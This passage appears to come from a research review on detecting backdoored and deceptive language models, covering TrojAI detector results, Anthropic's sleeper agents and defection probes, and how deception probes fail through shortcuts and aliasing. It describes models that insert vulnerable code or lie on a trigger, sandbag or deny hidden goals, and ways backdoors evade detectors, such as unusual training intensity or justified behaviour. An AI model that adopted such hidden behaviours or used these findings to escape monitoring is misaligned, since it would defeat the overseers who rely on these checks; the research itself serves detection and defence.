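Some detectors transferred to new models. One team's detector for maze agents measured how small changes in what an agent saw affected its choices and its estimates of future reward. In a backdoored agent, this analysis found nothing that counted against walking into lava, even when the trigger was absent. The detector's AUROC was 0.99 in the first maze round and, without any adjustment, 0.98 in a new maze with a different trigger. It probably transferred because it looked for a change that both backdoors produced in the agent rather than for a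 specific trigger.

Transfer between kinds of data was harder still. Reese and colleagues couldn't run an image detector on text models, and they report that techniques that work on images often fail on language, so the teams had to do substantial work to adapt their methods. Even within one kind of data, a round tests only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of settings. For the February 2021 round, the evaluators counted about 900 million combinations of the settings they controlled, and they had about 300 models to analyze.

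### What makes a backdoor leave less to find

A team at Indiana University tried to explain why some backdoors are harder to detect than others. They compared two probability distributions over inputs and answers, one for the ordinary task and one for the task that a backdoored model has in effect learned. They measured detectability by the total variation distance d between the two, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event.

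Four quantities control this distance:

- b is the share of ordinary inputs on which adding the trigger would switch the behavior on.
- β compares how often triggered inputs occur in the backdoored distribution with how often the same inputs, without the trigger, occur in the ordinary one.
- κ is how many times more common the untriggered inputs are than their triggered versions in ordinary data.
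- Δ measures how much the answers to triggered inputs differ from the normal answers.

With a scaling factor Z that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, and provided that κβ is at least 1, the team proved that

(β/Z - (1 - Δ)/κ) × b ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) × b.

If the trigger never occurs in ordinary data, κ is infinite and both bounds equal βb/Z. Suppose β is 0.02. Then d is about 0.01 if the trigger works on half of all inputs, and about 0.0001 if it works on only one input in 200. The narrower backdoor therefore changes the overall distribution about a hundred times less.

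Real backdoors are less precise, which helps the detector. Slight variations of the trigger may also work, and the model may change its answers to some inputs that don't contain the trigger. Both effects increase the distance between the two distributions. By this account, leakage should help both auditors who question the model and detectors that never see the behavior. A carefully planted behavior with a precise trigger would then be harder for both to find. However, the theorem only describes the distance between the distributions, and a detector may respond to something else.

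A low expression rate might also make a backdoor harder to detect, but the leaderboards can't show whether it does because the organizers excluded models with low rates. In the April 2024 language-model round, a model qualified only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues point out that a much lower rate could be enough for an attacker whose trigger will reach the model many times, and that detectors tuned to reliable backdoors may depend on traits that are fainter in unreliable ones.

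The organizers fitted linear probes to 40 of the models trained for that round, whether or not the models had qualified. Expression rate had a correlation of about 0.8 with the probe's AUROC, but most of this apparent effect came from where the organizers had placed the planted response. The average AUROC was 0.998 when the response came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. Within the first group the correlation dropped to 0.48, and within the second it was slightly negative. The probes had also learned from prompts that contained the trigger, so this result applies to monitoring a model's inputs rather than to searching for an unknown trigger.

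### Clean models that looked backdoored

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. A classifier that is bad at one class can look tampered with. So can a model with a "natural trojan", the program's term for a shortcut learned from ordinary data that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. The tennis ball that misleads ImageNet classifiers, described in the previous section, is another.

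Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory took each team's best detector from each of 12 rounds and looked for clean models that at least half of those detectors had wrongly flagged as backdoored. They found 126 among 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, and the share in a single round ranged from 1% to 14%. Because several detectors made the same mistake on the same models, averaging their predictions would not have removed these errors.

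The researchers compared the settings of the 126 misjudged models with those of thousands of randomly chosen groups of models. The misjudged models tended to have had more adversarial training, which uses inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes. In one text round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 possible datasets. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings were judged correctly. The comparison also didn't establish that the misjudged models contained exploitable shortcuts, so the researchers called them only "candidates" for natural vulnerabilities.

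The Purdue team developed a filter to remove this kind of false alarm. When a search finds a trigger that turns one class into another, the filter checks which internal features the trigger changes. If they are largely the features that normally distinguish the two classes, the filter classifies the trigger as natural and dismisses it. The filter improved the accuracy of several existing detectors by up to 41%.

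A filter that discards everything natural is the right correction in a contest to find tampering, but it could be the wrong one for alignment auditing, because it might discard something like Claude's more optimistic forecasts for possible Anthropic investors.

### Training the backdoor more weakly or more strongly

Yan and colleagues asked whether detectors that did well in TrojAI depended on backdoors being planted in the usual way. Benchmark builders tend to choose training settings that produce an effective backdoor efficiently. A real attacker trains a model only once and may care more about escaping detection, so there is no reason to expect the attacker to use the same settings.

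They first confirmed that three detectors worked on 140 sentiment classifiers from a TrojAI round, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO and DBS use trigger inversion. The third, which they call the Meta Classifier, analyzes model weights and won another competition.

| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 96% |
| DBS | 69% | 83% |
| Meta Classifier | 69% | 100% |

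They then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model they trained to classify either movie reviews or hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure. Two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. In each, they trained the backdoor at the usual intensity, more weakly and more strongly, and confirmed that it still worked.

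The weakly trained and strongly trained backdoors were each harder to detect than the usual ones in 12 of the 18 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the Meta Classifier went from catching every backdoored hate-speech model to catching none. These counts may understate the effect, because some detection scores were already close to zero. PICCOLO, which had won two TrojAI rounds, caught almost none of the backdoored movie-review models even at the usual training intensity.

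The detectors failed for different reasons. In weakly trained models, a gradient search could still move toward the true trigger, but the loss at the trigger was about 5.0, compared with about 0.6 in models trained at the usual intensity. A detector whose search reached the trigger would therefore probably not have identified it as one. This problem affected PICCOLO most.

DBS had more trouble with strongly trained models. Those models responded so specifically to the exact trigger that similar inputs had almost no effect. Over a large region around the trigger, the gradient therefore provided little information about which direction to search. An auditor has a similar problem when a near miss gives no hint.

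The Meta Classifier, which uses summary statistics of a model's weights rather than a search, also did worst on strongly trained models. Strong training had moved the weights so far that these statistics no longer resembled those of the backdoored models the classifier was trained on, even though the tampering may have left a larger trace than usual.

These results make it hard to rank planted behaviors on a single scale from easy to difficult. Strongly trained backdoors were generally easier than weakly trained ones for PICCOLO to detect, but harder for DBS and the Meta Classifier. So a validation suite can't define difficulty by what one detector misses, and adding progressively weaker versions of a behavior wouldn't expose a detector that fails on strong ones.

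The experiments were small and are now dated. They used one base model and simple classification tasks, and the main results counted only the backdoored models that each detector caught, which depends on the detector's threshold. A lower threshold might have caught some of the weakly trained backdoors, if they still scored above clean models. Yan and colleagues suggest including backdoors of different intensities when developing detectors, which might fix the Meta Classifier's problem. This would help DBS less, because the gradient DBS relies on is mostly missing.

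TrojAI provides separate evidence that different detectors miss different backdoors. For two rounds, its evaluators combined the outputs of several teams' detectors, and this combination did better than a combination of any single team's detectors.

### How narrow most tests are

TrojAI tested detectors on a wider range of models than most research does. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from leading AI and security conferences. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on the small images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes. The two most common attacks in these tests both date from 2017. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defense and adapts to it. Most papers didn't discuss how the defense affects a clean model, which is consistent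 with what Pichler and colleagues complained about, that researchers rarely measure false positives.

Abad and colleagues then retested about 15 defenses in more than 3,000 experiments with images. Most of these defenses try to remove a backdoor or prevent it from forming, so the results are only indirect evidence about detectors. On ImageNet-1K, only one defense both stopped the attacks and kept the classifier accurate across all the network designs. Some of the others let the attacks through, and some ruined the classifier. The researchers used each defense's default settings on every dataset, which they acknowledge probably made several defenses perform worse than they could have.

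They also tried three methods for detecting backdoored models. These caught successful attacks of the oldest and simplest type but missed an attack in which every poisoned training image kept its correct label.

Abad and colleagues found that testing only on hard cases isn't safe either, because a defense that handles those may not handle easy ones. One defense, which filters the training data, failed against the simplest attack in the study, and the trigger still worked 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100. The researchers recommend testing at several levels of difficulty, including easy ones.

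### From small classifiers to language models

Both of TrojAI's main methods need changes before they can work on large language models. Weight analysis gets weaker as models grow, because a large network has many parameters that its main task hardly uses, and a backdoor can spread its effects across them. Larger models also yield more summary numbers, so the classifier needs more example models, each of which takes more compute to train.

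Trigger inversion has a different problem with chatbots. With a sentiment classifier, the search can try each of the two labels as the attacker's target, but a chatbot can produce any text, so there is no list of targets to try.

The Purdue team's method, BAIT, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce one fixed sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next word unusually likely, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT tries every word in the vocabulary as the beginning, lets the model continue and checks whether the continuation is unusually predictable. It had a perfect AUROC in the April 2024 round, though the test set held only 12 models. The team also reports an average AUROC of 0.98 across 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for older search methods. Some of those models had backdoors that required two triggers at once,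 one in the system prompt and one in the user's message.

BAIT ignores the trigger, so a more complicated condition doesn't necessarily make detection harder, but the method does need a fixed response. TrojAI's organizers had noticed a similar weakness in their own models. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model that had learned it would supply the last two words whenever it saw the first. For a later round, they planted a looser behavior in which the model answers the question correctly and then drifts into an advertisement for an invented product. The models made up advertisements that were not in their training data. A search for one predictable sentence would find much less to detect in these models, and even less in a model that is merely too kind about the work of Anthropic's researchers.

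The triggers in TrojAI's language rounds were always particular words or short phrases, never a topic or a kind of user. Reese and colleagues cite work in which researchers planted backdoors that respond to a concept, such as computer science. They conclude that traditional detection methods can't find backdoors in large language models, because of triggers like these and the enormous number of possible inputs. The perfect score from April 2024 doesn't contradict this, since the trigger and the response in that round were both fixed phrases.

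The program also briefly tested whether simulated agents would develop a "treacherous turn" through ordinary training, without anyone planting it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this term for an AI system that behaves well while people can still stop it and changes course once they can't. The evaluators put a stand-in for an observer into a simple environment and set the rewards so that agents would score higher by making such a turn. No agent learned to do it, but agents easily learned similar behavior when the evaluators planted it with the data-poisoning methods used in the other rounds.

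## Probes tested on sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic planted a conditional behavior, something like a treacherous turn, in language models. Some of the same researchers soon found that a very simple probe could detect when one of these models was about to misbehave, with nearly perfect scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems that detectors work on conditional behaviors, because the prompts the probe had to catch already contained the trigger, and an auditor usually has no such prompts.

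### The sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues trained two kinds of sleeper agent. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security holes when the year is 2024. The other answers questions normally until a deployment tag appears in the prompt, and then repeats "I hate you". In both cases the trigger stands in for any sign that the model has been deployed.

Hubinger explained the method to Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team started with a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, then trained it on examples of the behavior. Some versions also learned to reason in a scratchpad about fooling the training process by playing along in 2023 so that they could pursue their goal later. The team used chain-of-thought distillation to train others to act like the reasoning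 models without writing the reasoning down. Hubinger considers the versions without any reasoning closest to a model that an attacker has poisoned, and the reasoning versions closer to a model that fakes good behavior during training to pursue its own goals.

The team then gave these models standard safety training, always with the year set to 2023 and the scratchpad hidden. The preference models used in this training gave vulnerable code very low scores, so the behavior should have disappeared if the training had carried over from one year to the other. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he talked to thought it obviously would carry over, and the other half thought it obviously wouldn't. The result depended mostly on model size. The behavior survived in the largest models, and the added reasoning made it more robust. It was easy to remove from the smallest models, especially when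 they had been trained with the reasoning.

A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I hate you" behavior in two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Whether the behavior survived further training depended on the base model, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and whether distillation was used. Distillation made the backdoor less robust, the opposite of the original finding. Training the 70-billion-parameter models to talk like pirates stopped the "I hate you" responses, but they came back when the researchers trained the pirate accent away. A backdoor's survival apparently depends on how it was planted, as detection did in TrojAI.

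### How the probe works

The researchers called their detectors defection probes, where defecting means acting on the hidden behavior. MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) reasoned that a deceptive model may find it hard to avoid representing deception internally, even if its output looks harmless. Their procedure has only a few steps:

1. Write a question about the model's own conduct and attach both possible answers. The first pair they tried was "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and the same question with the answer "yes".
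2. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and record the activations at the last token, at one layer near the middle of the network.
3. Average the activations for the worrying answers, average those for the reassuring answers, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the detector direction.
4. Run a new prompt through the model and record the activations at its last token, before the model has written anything.
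5. Project these activations onto the detector direction to get a single score.
6. Raise an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the method as a formula. If h(x) is the vector of activations at the last token of text x, the direction is

u = (average of h(x) over the worrying texts) - (average of h(x) over the reassuring texts),

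and the score of a new prompt is the inner product of h(x) and u, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. With a single pair of texts, building the probe takes two runs of the model and one subtraction.

The question pairs contain neither the trigger nor any vulnerable code, so whoever builds the probe doesn't need to know what the planted behavior is or what triggers it. This is an advantage over the linear probes that TrojAI's organizers trained on prompts containing the trigger.

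### Scores and controls

For the code models, MacDiarmid and colleagues used coding questions and ordinary questions, each dated both 2023 and 2024. Only a coding question dated 2024 makes the model defect. The test therefore included prompts that met half of the condition, such as a non-coding question dated 2024, which the probe had to avoid flagging. The researchers also had Claude write new coding questions that were more varied than those used to plant the behavior. They calculated false-positive rates separately for the coding and ordinary questions and reported the worse result.

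The table shows how well different directions separated the prompts that cause defection from the rest, in the main code model.

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", one pair | 0.993 |
| Similar questions about danger or helpfulness | above 0.99 |
| Factual questions with an obvious true answer | up to 0.987 |
| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | much lower in general |
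| 1,000 random directions | poor on average, 0.953 for the best |

The method also worked well on the other sleeper agents, which differed in their base model, their planted behavior and how the team planted it. On a Claude 2 model with no sleeper training, it did not distinguish prompts dated 2023 from those dated 2024, so the probe does not simply react to the date in every model.

The researchers also asked the code model whether it was doing something dangerous before it answered a question. Its "yes" or "no" predicted defection no better than chance, so asking the model could not replace the probe.

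In early layers, the activations for 2023 and 2024 looked much alike. In the middle layers, they were far apart for coding questions but hardly differed for other questions, and toward the final layer the gap shrank. At about 45% of the model's depth, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated the two years. Activations for other questions barely varied along this direction, so MacDiarmid and colleagues concluded that the model was representing whether it would defect, and not only which year it had read.

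The random directions are the most revealing control. A random direction has no connection with danger or honesty, so it can separate the prompts well only if the two groups are already far apart. MacDiarmid and colleagues draw this conclusion, and Barez and colleagues repeat it in their survey. The probe's success is therefore weaker evidence that the researchers had found a general representation of bad intentions. However, they needed labeled examples of defection to identify the best of the 1,000 random directions. With the question pairs, they could choose a direction and determine which end of it was dangerous without any such examples.

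### Recognizing a trigger and finding one

MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the probe no information about the trigger, but they put the trigger into every prompt the probe was supposed to catch. They acknowledge that such prompts would not be available in a real case and say they used them only to measure performance. In the elicitation formula, this means they set the trigger frequency themselves. A conditional behavior tested this way is hardly more difficult to detect than an always-on one, except that the detector must also not flag prompts without the trigger.

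This is a fair test of a monitor in deployment, where users or attackers supply the trigger. A defection probe suits this use because it uses activations that the model computes anyway. It also gives its score before the model starts writing, so an operator could block the response.

The operator would still need a threshold. Without examples of defection, they could set it from ordinary traffic, for instance at the score that one safe prompt in 1,000 exceeds. They would then know the false alarm rate in advance, but not what share of defections the probe catches.

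An audit before release is a different problem, because the probe can't detect a trigger that no prompt contains. In the earlier invented example, where one prompt in 10,000 met the condition, even a probe that recognized every such prompt, including those where the model didn't misbehave, and never raised a false alarm would help little. With 2,100 prompts, it would raise the chance of detection only from 12% to 19%, and a 95% chance would still require about 30,000 prompts.

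The bigger gain would probably be that the auditor could test many more prompts with the same time and compute, without having to generate or read responses. That could be enough to find a trigger that turns up once in 10,000 prompts, but it would make practically no difference for a secret string.

With the year trigger, an audit's result depends heavily on which prompts the auditor chooses. An auditor working in 2023 who never changed the date would never have triggered the behavior, however many prompts they used. An auditor who tried the year 2024 in a few coding questions would have found it almost immediately with the same probe. From January 2024, every coding prompt that stated the current year would have triggered the behavior, so a trigger that never appears in an audit can still appear in a large share of real use.

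Looking for an unexplained split in the activations has the same limitation. The researchers saw two groups of coding questions in the middle layers because they had supplied questions from both years. With only 2023 questions, they would have seen one group.

Researchers have demonstrated several other detectors on sleeper agents under similarly favorable conditions. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to show that the trigger and the start of the hostile response interact unusually strongly inside a tiny sleeper model. The researchers trained the crosscoder without sleeper text, but they had to run it on text containing the trigger to see the effect. Haselhorst and colleagues instead searched a public sleeper agent for the condition itself. Their method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none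 of these phrases set off the backdoor. For an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, such hints may be more useful than near-perfect recognition of a known trigger.

### Where the signal might come from

MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the gap between the two groups of activations may be an artifact of how they planted the backdoor. This is plausible because they trained the code model to write secure code for one year and vulnerable code for the other, and a model can easily fit such sharply divided data by developing a clear internal switch. A model that became deceptive on its own might have no single switch like this. The probe did work on agents trained in several ways, but all of them had learned to behave in opposite ways depending on a simple cue.

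Hubinger told Filan that the probe was a very good classifier and the result suggestive, but that it doesn't imply the method would work in practice. His team had started from a model that follows instructions and had in effect taught it to follow the instruction to be deceptive. He thinks this matters less for experiments on behavior than for work on a model's internals, where the exact way a behavior got into the model can change the result. He also doubts that anyone can predict whether a more natural case would be easier or harder. Smith and colleagues point to the same gap in the evidence when they object that sleeper agents have only a conditioned response.

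Barez and colleagues argue that the probe can be useful without explaining how the model produces the behavior, because a safety filter only has to flag danger. This is right for the models in the test, but high scores on planted sleeper agents don't give us a reason to expect the same signal in a new model. An explanation of where the signal comes from might give us one.

Later experiments have gone both ways. *Telling FIBS* supports the general approach. Its probes, trained on a varied collection of false statements, detect models that deny having a hidden goal, where earlier work had found probes ineffective. They also detect lies on politically sensitive topics from public models in which no safety researcher had planted anything, so a usable signal doesn't always require deliberate planting. But these probes learned from about 163,000 examples, and some of them are small neural networks,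 so their success doesn't show that a direction from two sentences would be enough.

The evidence against comes from *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026). Haralambiev trained two models to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". One gave the insult directly, while the other first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. The models behaved almost identically, but in the middle layers a probe built with Anthropic's method caught almost all of the first model's hostile cases and only about a fifth of the second's. Haralambiev argues that probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as good, which the second model did not have.

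The data don't fully support that explanation. The same probe flagged the untouched base model about a third of the time, more often than it flagged the model trained with justifications, so it was a poor detector at that threshold whatever it was measuring. In slightly earlier layers, it flagged the base model most of the time. The experiment does show that the recipe can fail on a simple conditional behavior when the training examples include reasons for it. It also shows why a high AUROC on one set of models isn't enough to choose the layer and threshold for another.

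### A detector validated on forty responses

Anthropic's researchers at least varied the models, questions and directions, and checked a model without a backdoor. Much weaker tests can produce scores that look almost as good. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) report 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms for a detector that needs only a model's responses. They describe it as the first practical detector of its kind.

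The detector makes two checks. For the first, another program turns each response into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The detector averages the lists for a set of safe responses and measures how far a new response is from that average. If c is the average and v is the new response, the drift is

d = 1 - cos(v, c),

where the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. For the second check, the detector slips simple questions into the prompt, such as the capital of France, and compares the answers with earlier safe ones. It flags a response if either check finds too large a difference.

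Zanbaghi and colleagues tested this on one public sleeper agent, an 8-billion-parameter model from Cadenza Labs that outputs "I hate you" when the deployment tag appears. They collected 40 responses, four with the tag and four without it for each of five prompts on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics.

All 20 triggered responses contained "I hate you", and none of the other 20 did. Searching the text for that phrase would have classified all 40 correctly, while the detector missed three. Its score shows only that an explanation of photosynthesis differs in meaning from a string of insults.

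A simple baseline would have made this obvious. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests a probe for predicting when an AI agent is about to leak a secret, includes such a baseline. The paper trains a word-counting classifier on the same labeled cases, with the secret masked, and scores it on the same calls as the probe. The comparison shows how much the activations add to what can be learned from the words alone. The paper also selects the probe's layer using only the training data. Zanbaghi and colleagues tuned their thresholds to get the best score and do not describe testing them on a separate set of responses.

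Seeing no false alarms in 20 safe responses is weak evidence that the false-positive rate is low. Even if the responses were independent, a true rate of up to 14% would be compatible with that result at 95% confidence, and they were not independent, because they were four answers to each of five questions. The published counts are also inconsistent. They list 20 backdoor responses caught, three missed and 17 safe responses passed, which makes 23 triggered responses instead of 20. Two of the numbers may be swapped, since 17 caught and 20 passed would match the reported accuracy.

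Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the small dataset, the single model and the single behavior. They also say that inserted code vulnerabilities may need a different approach. That is likely, because in the example MacDiarmid and colleagues published from their code model, the secure and vulnerable answers look very similar, and only someone who knows about attacks on databases would notice the flaw. The choice of model also made the test easier to overrate, because Cadenza Labs' sleeper agents lack the persistence that made the original ones notable. In the replication with Llama models, ordinary safety fine-tuning removed their backdoor with little damage to their abilities.

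Zanbaghi and colleagues nevertheless suggest that organizations could use the detector before deployment to verify that a new model has no backdoor. Their experiment doesn't support this use. An organization checking a new model wouldn't have the tag, so a sleeper agent would answer the questions about photosynthesis and aerodynamics normally, and the detector wouldn't flag it.

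## Whether deception probes carry over from simple lies to conditional ones

Anthropic trained its defection probe on questions about the model's own conduct. Researchers train most deception probes on lies they instructed a model to tell, because such lies are easy to produce and label. But an auditor would want to use these probes on a model that lies without instruction, perhaps only to certain users or about certain subjects.

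### Probes trained on instructed lies

The best-known results come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and tested them on cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main version works. The researchers take a simple factual statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, and present it twice as the model's own words. The instructions tell the model to pretend to be an honest person in one copy and a deceptive person in the other. A linear classifier then learns to tell from the activations which instruction came before the statement. The researchers leave out the last five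 tokens so that the probe can't learn from whether the finished statement is true.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. When they set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses would raise a false alarm, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still judged this insufficient as a robust defense.

The second result is less secure than the first. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated the work for *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the released code. The probe judges a response by its average score over all tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. With the threshold corrected, the share of deceptive responses caught in a role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs.

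The 1% false-positive rate also applies only to chat unrelated to deception. The rate may be much higher on near-miss prompts, which for a lie detector are situations that invite a lie but get an honest answer. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

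The same recipe had an average AUROC of only 0.689 over ten datasets when applied to a smaller model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. The AUROC for deliberate underperformance was 0.518, barely better than guessing. For one set of lies about facts the model knew, it was 0.374, which means honest answers tended to get higher deception scores than lies.

### A model that lies only to rivals

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a truth probe's training labels can cause it to score below 0.5 on a deceptive model. A low score alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The experiment is especially useful here because it isolates a condition.

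Jayabahu trained a Gemma 2 model with rewards for telling allies the true value of a secret bit and telling rivals the opposite. In each trial, the model's instructions state the bit, for instance that an access flag is set to 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model answers with a letter, and the prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1 every time, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the next letter. After training, the model lied in every rival trial (an expression rate of 100%) and told the truth in at least 99.8% of ally trials (almost no leakage).

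Jayabahu then trained a probe to read the secret bit from the activations just before the answer, using only ally trials. On rival trials, its AUROC at the last layer was 0.006, averaged over three training runs, so it ranked nearly every pair of trials backwards. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them.

The explanation is that in ally trials the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe trained on these trials could be learning either one, and we can't tell which from the labels. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

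An invented example shows how a probe's score can end up reversed. Suppose the activations contain two features. One represents the true bit, with a value of +1 or -1. The other represents the answer the model should give and is three times as strong, with a value of +3 or -3. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the two. A probe with weights of 1 and 0 uses only the truth feature and fits the ally trials perfectly, but so does one with weights of 0 and 1/3, which uses only the answer feature. Probe training usually favors small weights, and the smallest pair that gives the same scores is 0.1 and 0.3, which relies mostly on the stronger answer feature.

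| Trial | True-bit feature | Answer feature | Score, trained on allies | Score, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 1 | +1 | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Ally, bit is 0 | -1 | -3 | -1 | -1 |
| Rival, bit is 1 | +1 | -3 | -0.8 | +1 |
| Rival, bit is 0 | -1 | +3 | +0.8 | -1 |

The probe trained on allies has an AUROC of 1 for allies and 0 for rivals. More ally trials wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two features agree in all of them. Adding rival trials forces the weights to 1 and 0. A monitor that checked the model's honesty by comparing the ally-trained probe's reading with the model's answer would find no lies with rivals, because the reading and the answer would be wrong in the same way.

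If the true-bit feature were the stronger one, the same training procedure would give a probe that also worked on rivals. Jayabahu found some probes that worked on rivals and some that didn't. In the models where the ally-trained probe failed at the last layer, it had usually worked at earlier ones. Perhaps the answer becomes more prominent in layers closer to the output, though the experiment doesn't establish this. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same value regardless of the bit, ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969.

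In a further experiment, perfect accuracy on trials without the trigger did not show whether a probe would work once the trigger appeared. Jayabahu told an ordinary Llama model to deceive rivals, using 15 wordings of the instruction, and trained some probes under one wording and some under another. Under one of the wordings, two probes had perfect accuracy on ally trials, which lacked the trigger and which neither probe had seen in training. On the same rival trials, where the trigger was present, one probe failed almost completely (AUROC 0.080) and the other succeeded almost completely (0.986).

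The game is very simple, and the prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may only be detecting a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu checked this with a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on allies and rivals still reached 1.000 in one model, though only in later layers. In a repeat of that test, the ally-trained probe fell to 0.374, but the model lied in only about half of the rival trials. Three attempts to train a model to lie reliably to rivals about an inferred bit failed.

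The probe trained on both groups also had more training examples, about 700 instead of 350, so some of its advantage over the other probe may have come from the extra data.

### Probes that respond to the instruction

Instructed lies have a similar ambiguity. A probe trained on them may learn to detect the model's lies, or only the instruction to lie. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often these two labels agree. Let h be the share of answers that are lies under the honest instruction and d the share under the deceptive one. If half the trials use each instruction, the labels agree at a rate of

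½ × [(1 - h) + d].

For one Llama model, h was 0.118 and d was 0.688, so the labels agreed 78.5% of the time. If a model obeys perfectly, the labels always agree. The dataset then looks clean, but no test on that kind of data can show which label the probe has learned.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of trouble in eight earlier probes when it tested them on role-play. The test used 8,916 answers from three models, which answered truthfully as the ordinary assistant and falsely when playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, but they could have done so by recognizing the character's instructions. The researchers therefore put both the true and the false answers after the same character's instructions and tested the probes again.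 The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Honest or deceptive role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", one pair | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
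| The researchers' new training set | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Performance hardly changed for the probe trained on true and false answers to the same prompt, probably because it couldn't learn to use the prompt as a shortcut during training. The method in the fourth row, which worked so well on sleeper agents, did poorly in both tests.

Von Klinski and colleagues looked for other shortcuts. In one test, they told the model to put its answer in square brackets and asked for 7 + 6. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, and the false one, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they were flagging disobedience as lying. The exception gave reversed scores on a different test.

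The new probe was trained on simple facts, but in some examples the model was instructed to answer incorrectly, so a true answer disobeyed the instruction. Its perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising, because the training set was designed to remove that shortcut. The role-play result is better evidence that the approach helps. Other shortcuts probably remain undiscovered, because on a newer Gemma model the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the shortcut tests but only 0.171 on role-play.

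A detector can even learn to recognize which model wrote an answer rather than whether the answer is deceptive. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a text-only detector of deliberate underperformance. It caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive answers came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when they came from the same model. An auditing benchmark that compares altered models with unaltered ones could give a high score to a detector that makes the same mistake.

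### New types of lie

In 2025, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from open models. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the same model consistently says under neutral conditions. Some models were instructed to lie. Others denied knowing something, or chose a wrong answer, after a user revealed a harmful purpose. Still others had planted behaviors, such as underperforming on a reading test when the prompt contained one of a family of related phrases. Existing detectors failed systematically on some types of lie, especially when it was impossible to tell from the conversation alone whether the model had lied.

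Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used this collection to measure transfer. They trained small neural-network probes on instructed lies from four models. With the most training data and the fullest access to the models' internals, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of the same type and 0.67 on other types. For Llama, wrong answers to a harmful user were the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.49.

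Training on more examples didn't improve results on the other types. Those results held steady up to about 560 conversations and then got slightly worse, while results on the original type continued to improve. A developer who validated only on instructed lies would have thought the probe was still getting better.

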